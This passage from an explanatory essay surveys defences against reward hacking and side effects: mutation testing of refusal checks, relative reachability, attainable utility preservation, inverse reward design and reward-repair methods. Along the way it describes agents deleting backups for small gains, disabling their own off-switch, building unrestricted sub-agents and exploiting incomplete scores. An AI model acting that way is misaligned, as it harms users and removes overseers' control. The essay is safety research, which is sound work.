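Hill then compared two remedies. Fixing four further faults and adding tests for them left the number of protected original statements at 37. Writing a test for each unprotected refusal raised coverage to 112 of 119 statements, and later to all 146 in a larger version. Some of this gain follows from the method, because Hill wrote tests for the same statements that the measure counted. The result also comes from one program, studied by its own author. But it is a reason to test every important check, not only those that have already failed.

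A perfect result in mutation testing does not mean that the program has every check it needs, because the method can delete only checks that exist. The version with 146 protected refusals was supposed to verify that a package was complete, but it still accepted one containing a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. Hill also found seven cases in which the measuring tools reported success without measuring anything, including one that gave a perfect score.

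An operator could use the same method before starting an optimiser. In the errand example, deleting the permission check as a trial would show that the gate accepts the loss. The operator could then add a direct test that presents a stranger's login and passes only if the check refuses it. This test could also detect a masked deletion, because it examines the check itself rather than whether another safeguard prevents the final harm.

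Hill did not test this proposed use. It would suit checks written in code better than instructions to a model, because the effect of instructions varies between runs. It requires a list of the checks and one test run for each, but no estimate of how much harm each prevents. The margin-aware gate applies a related idea during the search.

### Penalising effects that nobody listed

All these measures require people to name a protection or at least decide where to look. Earlier researchers studying side effects tried to avoid this requirement. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a method called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The method penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty, even if nobody wrote a rule about vases, because no later action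 can restore the vase.

Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), considers goals instead of states. It gives the agent a set of extra goals, often random ones, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve them. In slightly simplified notation, the adjusted reward is

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

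Here *R* is the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it pursued extra goal *i* afterwards. *N* is the number of extra goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an agent can gain 0.1 by deleting a backup. If it does nothing, the attainable values of three extra goals are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If it deletes the backup, they are 0.9, 0 and 0.5, an average change of 0.2. With λ at 1, the adjusted reward for deletion is −0.1, so the agent leaves the backup alone, but with λ at 0.25 the reward is 0.05, so the agent deletes it. Because the penalty is weighted, a large enough gain can still outweigh it.

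Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, including one where a box pushed into a corner could not be retrieved. The method achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed when the agent could disable its own off-switch, because it penalises only losses of reachability and disabling the switch gave the agent more options. A second study in 2020 used larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. With one random extra goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many, but not all, side effects.

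Deleting a permission check increases what an agent can do, and relative reachability does not penalise such increases. Attainable utility preservation might penalise the deletion, but only if one of its extra goals depends on access to strangers' accounts.

Both methods depend on the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may interfere with changes that people make. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo the benefits of its own work to bring the world closer to that baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids these problems but can miss delayed effects. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent might build a second agent that the penalty does not restrict. If the penalty is too strong, the agent's safest choice is to do nothing.

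### Treating the score as incomplete evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants, rather than a complete description of it. The agent infers which true goals would have made that reward a sensible choice in the environments the designer had in mind. If several goals fit, it can plan cautiously.

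In one example, a robot's designer considers grass, dirt paths and a target, but never thinks of lava. The designer chose the stated reward for places without lava, so it does not indicate whether lava is harmful. A robot that maximises the reward literally may cross lava, whereas a cautious robot goes around it. In simulated tests, the cautious robot entered lava much less often.

By the same reasoning, a benchmark that includes no strangers' logins gives no evidence that using them is acceptable. An agent that reasoned this way would avoid them without a specific rule. But it would need to know which situations the benchmark covered and recognise a stranger's login as something new. The calculation is difficult beyond small problems, and the same caution would make an agent avoid harmless things that the benchmark didn't cover.

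*Correlated Proxies* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, supplements a faulty score by penalising a new policy for visiting states that a trusted reference policy rarely visits. The tests included simulated traffic control and blood-sugar management. The method doesn't need a list of protections, but it needs a reference policy that already behaves acceptably.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that starts with the designer's reward and learns corrections from people's choices between pairs of runs. In the paper's tests, this needed far fewer choices than learning a reward from scratch. But people can correct only what appears in the runs, and a reference policy helps only where behaviour differs from it. Neither method can therefore detect a missing permission check if no run includes a login by an unauthorised user.
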